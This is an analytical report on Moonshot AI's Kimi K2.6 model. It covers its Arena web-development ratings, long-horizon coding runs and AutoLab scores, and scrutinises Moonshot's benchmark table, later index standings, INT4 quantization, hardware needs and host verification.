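The best independent evidence comes from Arena, a company that ranks models by public vote. In its web development ranking, a user describes a website, two anonymous models build it and the user chooses the better one. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, which describes an earlier version called WebDev Arena, notes that users also see applications with errors, so a broken page can lose a vote.

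Arena converts the votes into ratings using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of votes:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

Arena added K2.6 on 22 April 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Four days later it ranked sixth of 67 models with 1,529 points, as reported in *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*. These were some of the models ahead of it:

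| Model | Rating on 26 April 2026 | Expected share of votes against K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,565 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,548 | 53% |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 1,534 | 51% |

Voters would thus have preferred K2.6's page to Claude Opus 4.7's nearly half the time. In a post about the launch, Arena ranked K2.6 second among open models for web development, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and called it a big improvement over K2.5.

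Those ratings drew on only a few days of votes, but later ones are similar. Arena's September table lists a Moonshot model with the same licence, price and context window as K2.6. It scored 1,509 points (±7) from 9,593 votes. An entry that appears to be K2.5 scored 1,436, which means voters would choose K2.6 over its predecessor about 60% of the time.

By then, K2.6 had fallen to 41st of 127 models. Its rating had barely changed, so it fell mainly because better models had arrived. The leader, an OpenAI model, had 1,796 points and would beat K2.6 in about 84% of votes. One of the newer models was Moonshot's own K3. When it launched in July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in Arena's blind tests preferred it to every leading US model for front-end coding. In September, K3 had 1,674 points. On 23 November, Arena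 (2026) listed 162 models, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,851 points and the fifteenth-placed model at 1,723.

Arena's ranking is better evidence about K2.6 itself than Kimi Design Bench is. Arena labels entries that ran in a developer's own harness, such as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. K2.6's entry has no such label, so it probably ran in Arena's standard setup, without the templates and tools behind Moonshot's examples. The ranking therefore doesn't measure the quality of pages from Moonshot's own service.

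The April Arena votes also provide little evidence about logins and databases because they concern front ends. Arena did not open a separate full-stack leaderboard until 28 July.

In May, Arena reported that voters in some of its comparisons favoured the model on the left, and it corrected the text, vision, search and document rankings for this bias. It didn't correct the web development ranking or say whether those votes had the same bias. If the software assigns sides at random, the bias adds noise but doesn't favour any one model.

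### Building from a picture

None of these votes test the other half of Moonshot's claim, that K2.6 can build an interface from an image. Arena has an Image-to-WebDev leaderboard for that, but its changelog up to 26 October doesn't list K2.6 among the additions.

Research benchmarks measure this skill more precisely than votes do. *Vision2Web* has 193 tasks, with 918 images of the intended pages and 1,255 test cases. The tasks progress from static pages, which have to work on desktop, tablet and phone, to interactive front ends and complete full-stack systems. The benchmark scores appearance and function separately, so looking good doesn't make up for broken buttons in a page's function score. It would suit K2.6 well, because the three levels of tasks cover nearly everything Moonshot claims about the model's interface design. Moonshot's results table doesn't include *Vision2Web* or any other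 test of turning images into code.

Another test, *Benchmark · Leaderboard*, shows how hard it is to follow a mock-up closely. It uses designs for ten apps, made in the professional design program Figma, on which people marked 458 elements across 128 pages. Agents receive a picture of each page and other specifications. The score for putting an element in the right place is multiplied by the score for making it behave correctly, so a perfectly placed button that does nothing earns no credit.

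The best of nine agents, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.274 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.246 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.190. K2.6 wasn't tested, but its Arena ratings were close to Opus 4.7's, and there is no reason to expect it to do much better than the leaders here. A model can evidently please Arena voters with a page of its own design and still be poor at building one specified by a designer. Pages that K2.6 builds from finished designs are worth checking against the original for sizes, colours and behaviour.

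### What votes miss

Design Arena's *Methodology* describes another public ranking, in which users compare four anonymous models' answers to the same prompt in five paired votes. The company counts every vote equally and filters none out, so a vote cast after a glance at the opening screen counts as much as one cast after ten minutes of careful use. Votes mostly reflect which page looked better after a short visit, which suits K2.6's strengths because Moonshot put so much emphasis on hero sections and animation.

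Voters catch some accessibility failures. In Y Combinator's *Design Arena*, the founders complain that models still produce white text on a white background, which anyone would notice. Voters are more likely to overlook pale grey text. The common grey #999999 on white has a contrast ratio of 2.8 to 1, well below the 4.5 to 1 that the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines require for ordinary text. A voter with good eyesight may find it elegant even though many older visitors can't read it.

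The effects that Moonshot advertises also create accessibility problems. A screen reader can't read words drawn inside a WebGL scene unless the code also supplies them as text. Scrolling animations make some people dizzy, and the browser setting that reduces motion works only if the page's code supports it. A voter who doesn't use that setting won't find out whether the page supports it.

Security is even harder to judge by looking. Suppose the silversmith's site shows a customer's booking at an address ending in 17. If the server doesn't check who is making the request, anyone can change the number to 18 and read the next customer's name and telephone number. The login page would still work in a demonstration. The site might also store passwords as plain text, which no visitor could see. Moonshot publishes no security tests of the sites K2.6 generates, so even if a site is described as "production-ready",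 a developer should review any page with a login or a database before real customers use it.

Poor maintainability shows up later still. K2.6 might define the site's green once and refer to it everywhere, or write the colour code separately in 40 places. Both versions look the same on the day of the vote. When the silversmith wants a different green, the first version needs one edit, while the second needs 40 and there is a good chance of missing some.

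Votes on single prompts don't show whether a model's pages all look alike, either. If K2.6 gave all 30 Los Angeles shops a dark opening screen with large white letters and a slow fade, each page might win its comparison, and the repetition would be visible only to someone who looked at several of the sites. Training a model to satisfy a judge's taste could encourage such uniformity, although the several rubrics Moonshot used for K2.5 may counteract it. Measuring it would require comparing many pages by one model, whereas Arena and Design Arena compare pages by different models for the same prompt.

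## Long-horizon coding and what the benchmark results show

Long-horizon coding is programming work that takes an agent hundreds or thousands of actions, usually over several hours. The agent reads code, makes a change, runs the program, checks the result and decides what to try next, without a person directing it.

Long jobs are harder partly because mistakes accumulate. Suppose each action had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an error that the agent never fixed. The agent would get through 100 actions without such an error about 90% of the time, but through 4,000 actions less than 2% of the time. An agent therefore has to notice and repair nearly all of its mistakes to finish long jobs.

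### Moonshot's long runs

Moonshot AI's announcement describes three long runs. In one, K2.6 downloaded Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, to a Mac and wrote a program in Zig, a little-used programming language, to run it. K2.6 worked for more than 12 hours, making over 4,000 tool calls and 14 rounds of changes. The program's speed rose from about 15 tokens per second to about 193. Moonshot says this is about 20% faster than LM Studio, a popular app for running models on personal computers.

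The thirteenfold gain means little by itself, because K2.6 also wrote the slow first version. LM Studio is a better baseline, but the announcement doesn't say whether both programs stored the small model's weights in the same format. A program that uses 4-bit weights reads less data from memory and can run up to four times as fast as one that uses 16-bit weights.

K2.6's context window has room for only about 65 tokens per call across 4,000 tool calls, far too few for code and program output. The harness must therefore have removed or condensed earlier material many times, and K2.6 still made progress.

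In another run, K2.6 worked for 13 hours on exchange-core, an open-source engine that matches buy and sell orders for a financial exchange. It tried 12 optimization strategies, made over 1,000 tool calls and changed more than 4,000 lines of code. To find the slow parts, it studied flame graphs, which are charts of where a program spends processor time or memory. Moonshot reports two measures of speed, in millions of transactions per second, but doesn't define them:

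| Measure | Before | After | Increase reported by Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medium" throughput | 0.43 | 1.24 | 185% |
| "Performance" throughput | 1.23 | 2.86 | 133% |

One change was from "4ME+2RE" to "2ME+1RE", which probably means from four matching threads and two risk-checking threads to two matching threads and one risk-checking thread. Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time, and using fewer can help when they compete for the same processor cores. The best number depends on the machine, so some of the gain might disappear on other hardware. K2.6 made the engine more than twice as fast, which makes it hard to believe Moonshot's claim that the engine was already near its performance limits.

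In the longest run, Moonshot's reinforcement learning infrastructure team had an agent based on K2.6 monitor its systems, respond to incidents and carry out routine operations for five days. Moonshot published an anonymized log but didn't report in the announcement how many incidents the agent handled, how many it got wrong or how often an engineer stepped in. The agent may also have worked for much less than five days, since a monitoring agent spends much of its time waiting.

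### What selected successes can show

These cases are good evidence that K2.6 can sometimes do useful work for many hours, but they don't show how often, because Moonshot doesn't say how many projects it tried. A model that succeeded one time in ten would still have an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

The Zig and exchange-core projects also suit an unattended agent unusually well, because K2.6 could measure the speed after every change, keep the change if it helped and undo it if it didn't. A request to make a program easier to use has no comparable measurement, and a misunderstanding in the first hour of a 12-hour run could spoil the rest of the work.

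Moonshot doesn't mention testing whether the faster exchange-core still matches orders exactly as the old one did. This matters because changes to threads can introduce errors that appear only when two events happen at nearly the same moment.

Running time is a poor measure of difficulty. K2.6 made a tool call about every 11 seconds in the Zig project and at least once every 47 seconds or so in exchange-core. Faster servers or quicker tests would have shortened both runs without making the programming easier.

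### An independent test of long runs

Unlike Moonshot's cases, a benchmark can report failures as well as successes on a fixed set of tasks. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 tasks, many of them similar to the Zig and exchange-core projects. Each task starts with a working but inefficient solution, which the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve. Hidden tests check the result. Every model had three attempts at each task in the same harness, Terminus-2.

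For tasks about speed, the score is

½ × log(starting time / final time) / log(starting time / reference time)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Matching a reference solution written by a person therefore earns 0.5. In one task, the starting code took 750 milliseconds and the reference took 100. K2.6's best attempt reached somewhere between 50 and 80 milliseconds, worth 0.56 to 0.67, and then stopped improving. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds, worth 0.93, after 44 rounds of changes and measurements in about 40 minutes.

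These are the average scores over three attempts:

| Model | All tasks | System optimization | Puzzles | Model development | GPU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

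K2.6 came third among the 11 models in the main comparison and first among the open-weight models, just ahead of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which scored 0.45. Nearly all of its gain over K2.5 came from system optimization, the kind of work in Moonshot's Zig and exchange-core examples. K2.6 scored slightly lower than K2.5 in model development and GPU code, so those examples are a poor guide to its improvement in other areas.

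K2.6's results also varied a lot between attempts. It averaged 0.46, but its score rises to 0.60 if only the best of the three attempts at each task is counted. A company that publishes its best run will make its model look better than it is in ordinary use, even if every number is accurate.

K2.6 scored zero on one puzzle because it ran out of time in all three attempts. It took only 2 to 11 actions in each attempt and spent nearly all of the two hours reasoning. Some other open-weight models failed in the same way, but none of the closed ones did. GPT-5.4, by contrast, often submitted its work after very little exploration, so its low score is weak evidence that it is a worse programmer than K2.6.

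### How much the harness matters

Xu and colleagues also ran four models in two other harnesses, on the 25 tasks that don't need a GPU. They used pi-mono, a lightweight program, and mini-SWE-agent, to which they added instructions to keep optimizing and not to submit the first working version.

On the same tasks, K2.6 averaged 0.21 in pi-mono, about 0.50 in Terminus-2 and 0.64 in the modified mini-SWE-agent. Which model did better depended on the harness, as GPT-5.4 scored much higher than K2.6 in pi-mono, with 0.50, but much lower in mini-SWE-agent, with about 0.37.

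K2.6 scored higher in mini-SWE-agent than in pi-mono, but an average attempt cost $2.05 instead of $0.40, mainly because the agent did more work before stopping. Anyone who gives K2.6 a long job should explicitly tell it to keep testing and improving, and should set a time limit for each response so that one chain of reasoning can't use up the whole budget.

Moonshot AI recommends its own Kimi Code program as the harness for K2.6 in its model card. *AutoLab* didn't test Kimi Code, so K2.6 might do better with it than with any of these three harnesses.

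### Moonshot's benchmark table

The announcement compares K2.6 with K2.5 and three closed models that were among the best in early 2026. This selection covers text, coding and agent tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | K2.6 | K2.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Make difficult changes to real software projects | 58.6 | 50.7 | 57.7 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
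| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in Python projects | 80.2 | 76.8 | – | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete technical jobs on a command line | 66.7 | 50.8 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific research | 52.2 | 48.7 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 58.9 |
| Toolathlon | Do multi-step jobs across many applications | 50.0 | 27.8 | 54.6 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| APEX-Agents | Do tasks from banking, consulting and law | 27.9 | 11.5 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
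| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 73.1 | 63.3 | 75.0 | 72.7 | – |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 83.2 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 85.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions using search and code | 54.0 | 50.2 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 51.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Answer the same questions unaided | 34.7 | 30.1 | 39.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90.5 | 87.6 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
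| HMMT, February 2026 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 92.7 | 87.1 | 97.7 | 96.2 | 94.7 |

K2.6 scored higher than K2.5 on every test in Moonshot's full table. It beat all three closed models on SWE-Bench Pro, on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and on DeepSearchQA. Most of its other agent scores were within a few points of theirs.

Without tools, K2.6 scored lowest of the four models on four of the five reasoning and knowledge tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised its score by 19 points and Gemini's by 7, which moved K2.6 from almost 10 points behind Gemini to slightly ahead. Its vision results follow the same pattern. K2.6 seems to have less stored knowledge than these rivals but to make up much of the difference by searching and calculating.

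K2.6 more than doubled K2.5's score on APEX-Agents but, even with tools, stayed at least 4 points behind every closed model. The benchmark's tasks are closer to ordinary office work than web searches are, and every model in the table failed about two thirds of them or more.

Claw Eval, a test for assistant-style agents, measures reliability as well as ability. Each model tries every task three times:

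| Model | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Solved only sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 62.3 | 18.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.4 | 52.3 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 60.3 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4 | 70.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9 | 57.8 | 25.1 |

K2.6 was about as consistent as GPT-5.4 and clearly less consistent than Claude. The middle column of scores matters most for an agent that works overnight without supervision. Claude led K2.6 by 8 points in that column, although at their best the two could solve almost the same share of tasks.

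The SWE-Bench Verified scores deserve little weight. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The scores for K2.6, Claude and Gemini are also within 0.6 points of one another, a difference of three problems out of 500.

### Did K2.6 improve as much as the table suggests?

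A footnote in the announcement says that both Kimi models ran in thinking mode, but this is almost certainly wrong for K2.5 on some of the coding tests. Its scores on Terminal-Bench and all three versions of SWE-Bench match those in the *Kimi K2.5* report to the decimal point, and Moonshot obtained those with thinking mode off, according to that report. Moonshot most likely copied the old scores into the new table and wrote a general footnote that didn't apply to them.

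The error matters most for Terminal-Bench. K2.5 ran without thinking because Moonshot's context management for thinking mode didn't work with the Terminus-2 harness. K2.6 ran with thinking and the "preserve thinking" option on. The rise from 50.8 to 66.7 therefore combines a better model with a more favourable setting. Moonshot hasn't published the results needed to separate the two effects, either for K2.5 with thinking or for K2.6 without it. Some of the improvement is probably real, since K2.6 also beat K2.5 in *AutoLab*, where both used Terminus-2.

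The same mismatch is harmless for SWE-Bench. K2.5 did best on these tests with thinking off, according to the K2.5 report, so the table compares K2.6 with its predecessor's stronger setting. Both models also used an in-house harness with the same six tools. Moonshot averaged K2.6's coding scores over ten runs and K2.5's over five, which is enough to keep random variation small. K2.6's gains of 3.4 points on Verified, 3.7 on Multilingual and 7.9 on Pro are therefore among the more trustworthy in the table.

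The WideSearch comparison has a similar problem to the Terminal-Bench one, because only K2.6 had context management. Context management had raised K2.5's BrowseComp score by enough that it could explain all of K2.6's 8-point gain on WideSearch. DeepSearchQA is a cleaner comparison because neither model had context management. K2.6 still gained about 6 points in accuracy there.

Outside the vision tests, K2.6's largest gains over K2.5 were 22 points on Toolathlon, 26 on MCPMark (another test of tool use) and 16 on APEX-Agents. These gains are also the hardest to check. According to the announcement, scores without an asterisk come from official reports. K2.5's scores on these tests have no asterisk, but the K2.5 report doesn't include them. Moonshot may have taken them from the benchmarks' own websites or run the tests itself. Differences in test settings alone are unlikely to explain gains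 this large, but their exact size is uncertain.

Smaller differences apply to the whole table. For example, K2.5's general setting was top-p 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens when the model picks the next one, while K2.6's was 1.0, which allows all of them. This probably changed the scores very little.

### Are the comparisons with closed models fair?

Moonshot ran some of the tests on competing models itself and took the rest of their scores from other companies. On SWE-Bench Pro, K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 0.9 points, or about seven of the 731 public tasks. Moonshot measured K2.6's score with its own harness. GPT-5.4's score lacks the asterisk that marks Moonshot's own tests, so it presumably comes from OpenAI's report. Because the harnesses probably differed, the result is best read as a tie, which is still impressive for a model that anyone can download.

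The DeepSearchQA comparison is weaker still. Moonshot took the closed models' scores from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 19 points in accuracy, but the two models used different search tools and surrounding software.

Even tests without tools can give inconsistent results when the scores come from different testers. On IMO-AnswerBench, a mathematics test, the table lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 75.3, a score taken from a post by the Chinese company Z.ai. Moonshot had earlier measured 78.5 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The newer Claude might be worse at these problems, but a difference in testing is at least as likely. K2.6's lead of almost 11 points over Claude is therefore doubtful.

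Moonshot's two internal benchmarks add little evidence, because outsiders can't run them and the text of the announcement gives no scores. Kimi Code Bench covers complicated programming tasks from start to finish. Kimi Claw Bench tests background agents on coding, messaging apps, research, scheduled tasks and memory use. Moonshot says K2.6 is significantly better than K2.5 on both.

### Independent results at launch

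When K2.6 came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 54 points on its Intelligence Index, the highest score for an open-weight model. Only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher, each with 57. Ten days later, GPT-5.5 led with 60 points and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had tied with K2.6 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026).

K2.6 had the highest overall score among open-weight models, though it did not lead on most of the ten tests in the index. According to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, it ranked first among them on GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher on five others. Moonshot advertised K2.6 mainly as an agent, but its lead over other open models came from science questions and scientific code.

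Independent scores largely confirm Moonshot's figures for tests without tools. Doubleword, which built an open replacement for Agent Swarm, lists K2.6's score on the Artificial Analysis index along with results of 91% on GPQA-Diamond, 53% on SciCode and 36% on Humanity's Last Exam. Moonshot reported 90.5% on GPQA-Diamond and 52.2% on SciCode. On Humanity's Last Exam, it reported 34.7% for all questions and 36.4% for those without images.

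Agent scores are harder to confirm because outside testers use other tasks and harnesses. The closest check is GDPval-AA, in which models do office work such as preparing presentations and analyses, and can use the web and run code. Its ratings work like Arena's, so K2.6's score of 1,520 against K2.5's 1,309 means that K2.6's work should win about 77% of comparisons between them. Artificial Analysis ran both models in its own harness, which makes the result strong evidence of real improvement.

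K2.6 trails the best closed models by more on GDPval-AA than on the overall Intelligence Index. In a newsletter that collects benchmark results, Doroshenko lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 1,753 on GDPval-AA. At that rating, Claude's work would win about 79% of comparisons with K2.6's, although the two models were only 3 points apart on the Intelligence Index.

Doroshenko also reports results from MathArena, an independent mathematics benchmark. K2.6 scored 72% on questions drawn from recent research papers, ranking third of 26 models, but only 51% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, ranking third of seven. The Olympiad requires complete proofs, whereas the contests in Moonshot's table mostly require only a final answer. K2.6's scores above 90% on those contests are therefore not evidence that it can write a sound proof.

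### Where K2.6 stands in late 2026

Artificial Analysis has replaced the tests in its index several times since April, generally with harder ones. K2.6's score has fallen from 54 to 27 as a result, although the model hasn't changed. Only scores from the same version of the index can be compared, so Raschka's gallery of model designs stores each version's scores separately.

In July, K3 scored 57 and K2.6 about 44, according to Artificial Analysis. The gap was much larger on AA-Briefcase, which tests long office tasks. K3's rating there was 732 points higher, enough to win almost 99% of comparisons. K3 also averaged 120,000 output tokens over 83 turns per task, compared with 42,000 over 54 turns for K2.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Part of K3's advantage may come from its longer runs.

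Version 4.3 of the index followed in September and included AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 business workflows in simulated applications such as Gmail and Salesforce. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 53 points each, according to the announcement as reproduced in the newsletter The Code. K2.6 has 27 on this version, according to Doubleword. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) vs. Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning)* lists K3 at 44 and K2.5 at an estimated 23, so K2.6 is now much closer to its predecessor than to its successor.

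Moonshot's K3.1 Pro raised the company's score to 55 in October. TechNode reports that Moonshot gave it additional reinforcement learning for coding and long-running agent tasks, among other things. The effect on long tasks was large. Franzen reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a successor to the test in K2.6's table, rose from 13% for K3 to 67% for K3.1 Pro. K2.6 would probably score very low on this test, since it is well behind K3 on other agent tests. Its 66.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 can't be compared with K3.1 Pro's 67% because the newer test is far harder.

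On SWE-Marathon, a test of extended coding, Moonshot reports scores of 51.7 for K3.1 Pro, 46.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for GPT-6 Astra. On these results, Moonshot has stayed competitive in long-horizon coding, but with a model almost three times the size of K2.6.

Artificial Analysis now labels K2.6 "deprecated" and suggests K3 instead, though ten companies still offered K2.6 through an API at the start of December. K2.6 costs $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens on Moonshot's API, less than half the price of K3.1 Pro. But other open-weight models had already made K2.6 hard to recommend by July. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same index score and cost about four cents per task, and GLM-5.2 scored 7 points higher with only 753 billion parameters.

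## The released weights: four-bit format, licence and safety testing

Anyone who has downloaded K2.6 can keep running it even if companies stop offering it. The download is about 595 GB because Moonshot stores nearly all the parameters in about four bits each. At 16 bits each, the parameters would take up more than three times as much space.

### How four bits can hold a weight

Four bits can represent only 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7, but most of a model's weights are small fractions. INT4 quantization therefore divides the weights into groups and stores a four-bit integer for each weight, plus one 16-bit number, called the scale, for each group. Multiplying a weight's integer by its group's scale gives an approximation of the original weight.

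Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.035. Dividing it by 7 gives a scale of 0.005, and four weights from the group become:

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.035 |
| −0.021 | −4.2 | −4 | −0.020 |
| 0.008 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.010 |
| −0.001 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.000 |

One unusually large weight can make the other weights in its group less accurate. If another weight in this group were 0.350, the scale would have to be 0.05, and the four weights above would be decoded as 0.05, 0, 0 and 0. Small groups limit this error to a few weights, but they need more scales.

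K2.6 uses groups of 32 weights, according to *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*, a user's conversion of the model. A reply in *Q4_0=INT4?*, ChuckMcSneed's forum thread about K2 Thinking, describes groups of the same size with one 16-bit scale each. The scale adds half a bit to each four-bit weight, for a total of 4.5 bits.

Moonshot seems to use only 15 of the 16 four-bit values, from −7 to 7. ubergarm raised this possibility in *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF* after converting that model to another format, and Unsloth's guide to running K2.6 locally gives good evidence for it. The usual conversion method, which assumes that the integers reach −8, introduced an error of 1.8%. Changing the 8 to a 7 reduced the error to almost nothing.

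### Which weights are in four bits

The quantization method comes from K2 Thinking. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes it as "weight-only" quantization of the mixture-of-experts components. SemiAnalysis found that the configuration file of K2.7 Code, which uses the same method, excludes attention, the shared experts, the dense network in the first layer, the output vocabulary table, the vision encoder and the projector from quantization. That leaves the selectable experts, which hold about 99% of the parameters.

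Leaving the rest of the language model unquantized is sensible. Quantizing it would make the download only about 17 GB smaller, and because every token passes through those parts, rounding errors there would affect everything the model writes.

"Weight-only" means that the hardware converts the integers back into 16-bit numbers before calculating with them, so the format saves memory and the time spent reading it but does not reduce the amount of arithmetic.

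### Rounding during training or afterwards

The simplest way to quantize a model is to finish training it and then round the weights. Moonshot AI explains that this often makes reasoning models much worse because they write long outputs. Rounding introduces a small error in each token's probabilities, and over tens of thousands of tokens, any of these errors can send the reasoning in the wrong direction.

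For K2 Thinking, Moonshot used quantization-aware training during post-training. As *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* explains, the training software simulates the low precision but keeps the weights themselves in full precision. In each step, it:

1. makes temporary copies of the weights, rounded to four-bit values
2. runs the model with the rounded copies and measures how well it does
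3. uses the result to adjust the precise weights

For example, a precise weight of 0.0120 is 2.4 times a scale of 0.005, so the model uses the integer 2. If two training steps each add 0.0003, the weight becomes 0.0126, or 2.52 times the scale, and the model switches to 3. If the software had kept only the integer, it would have rounded away both adjustments. Training can also change other weights to compensate for the rounding, because it measures the errors of the rounded model.

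Rounding complicates training because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the integer the same, which makes the gradient zero. Developers usually calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding. Moonshot didn't specify in its announcement whether it did this.

All of K2 Thinking's published scores come from the INT4 version, so they apply to the model that people can download. Some developers instead test a model at high precision, and users have to test the compressed copy themselves. But with only INT4 scores, readers can't tell whether the format reduced K2 Thinking's accuracy, or by how much.

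Later conversions of K2.6 to other four-bit formats did little damage. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* compares the original with a version that also rounds the numbers passing through the experts:

| Test | INT4 original | NVIDIA's format |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| SciCode | 52.6 | 54.4 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 75.6 | 76.5 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 71.0 | 71.8 |
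| IFBench (following instructions) | 73.9 | 73.9 |

A simpler round-to-nearest conversion, *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*, lost 0.57 points on MMLU. Both conversions started from weights that training had already adapted to four bits, so neither result shows that quantization-aware training was unnecessary.

### Download size

The parameter counts and the 4.5 bits per weight are enough to predict the size of the download:

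| Part | Parameters (billions) | Size as released (GB) | Size in 16 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts | 1,014.7 | 571 | 2,029 |
| Rest of the language model | 11.7 | 23 | 23 |
| Vision encoder and projector | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,026.9** | **595** | **2,054** |

The prediction agrees with the size that Hyperstack, a cloud company, reports for K2.6, which is about 595 GB. The format takes up 71% less space than 16-bit weights. The saving over Moonshot's earlier K2 is smaller because that release already used 8-bit weights. Artificial Analysis (2025) put K2 at just over 1 TB and K2 Thinking at about 594 GB.

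Moonshot says INT4 roughly doubled K2 Thinking's generation speed, but the announcement doesn't specify the baseline. Compared with 16-bit weights, a doubling is about what one would expect when the model serves a single user, because the hardware would read about 33 GB of weights per token in the mixed format instead of 63 GB. The gain is less than fourfold because Moonshot left parts of the model in 16 bits, and those parts account for about two thirds of the 33 GB.

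### Hardware

K2's 8-bit weights needed at least 16 H800 GPUs, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6 Deployment Guide* gives commands for running K2.6 on a single server with eight H200s.

Hyperstack considers eight H100s, with 80 GB each, the smallest practical setup for a quick test. The weights leave only about 45 GB of their 640 GB for everything else. If every GPU holds a full copy of the key-value cache, as is common, each has under 6 GB for it, enough for about 80,000 tokens at most. A server that fits the weights may therefore be too small for the long tasks that Moonshot advertises. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, have room for about three full 256K-token windows.

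Owners of cheaper GPUs can keep most of the experts in ordinary memory and run them on the CPU. In Moonshot's example, a machine with eight NVIDIA L20 GPUs and two Intel CPUs processes prompts at 640 tokens per second and generates 24.5 tokens per second with 48 requests at once. If the second figure is the total, each request gets about one token every two seconds.

The other option is to compress the weights further. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* measures perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (lower is better), on Wikipedia articles:

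| Average bits per weight | Size (GiB) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4.55 | 544 | 1.84 |
| 3.85 | 460 | 1.90 |
| 3.25 | 388 | 1.98 |
| 2.76 | 329 | 2.22 |
| 2.26 | 270 | 2.67 |
| 1.83 | 219 | 3.33 |

Quality falls slowly as the weights are compressed to about three bits, and quickly below that. But the test used passages of only 512 tokens, so it is a poor guide to how a compressed K2.6 would perform over an hour of reasoning and tool calls. A two-bit copy intended for use as an agent is best tested on the actual work first.

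### Why hosts get different scores from the same weights

After K2 Thinking came out, users told Moonshot AI that the model's benchmark scores looked wrong. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these cases to incorrect sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Moonshot then found a large gap on one benchmark between its own API and another company's, and further tests showed such gaps were widespread.

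A host can run the right weights and still serve the model incorrectly. Its software may format the conversation wrongly, drop earlier reasoning during a series of tool calls, resize images badly or corrupt the key-value cache. A host may also compress the weights or the cache further to save money.

NVIDIA's scores for the INT4 original are within half a point of Moonshot's on GPQA-Diamond and SciCode, but almost 4 points lower on MMMU-Pro (75.6 against 79.4). The MMMU-Pro gap is too large to be chance on a test with more than 1,700 questions. The way NVIDIA presented the images or wrote the prompts may explain it, since its text scores are normal.

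Moonshot released Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside K2.6 so that users and hosts could check for such problems. It has six parts:

| Check | What it can reveal | Result for Moonshot's API |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Sampling settings that the host doesn't enforce | Every test must pass |
| OCRBench | Broken image handling, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | Errors in preparing different kinds of image | 78.8 |
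| AIME 2025 | Cache bugs and quantization damage in long outputs | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format | Reference for other hosts |
| SWE-Bench | Faults that affect whole coding tasks | Not public |

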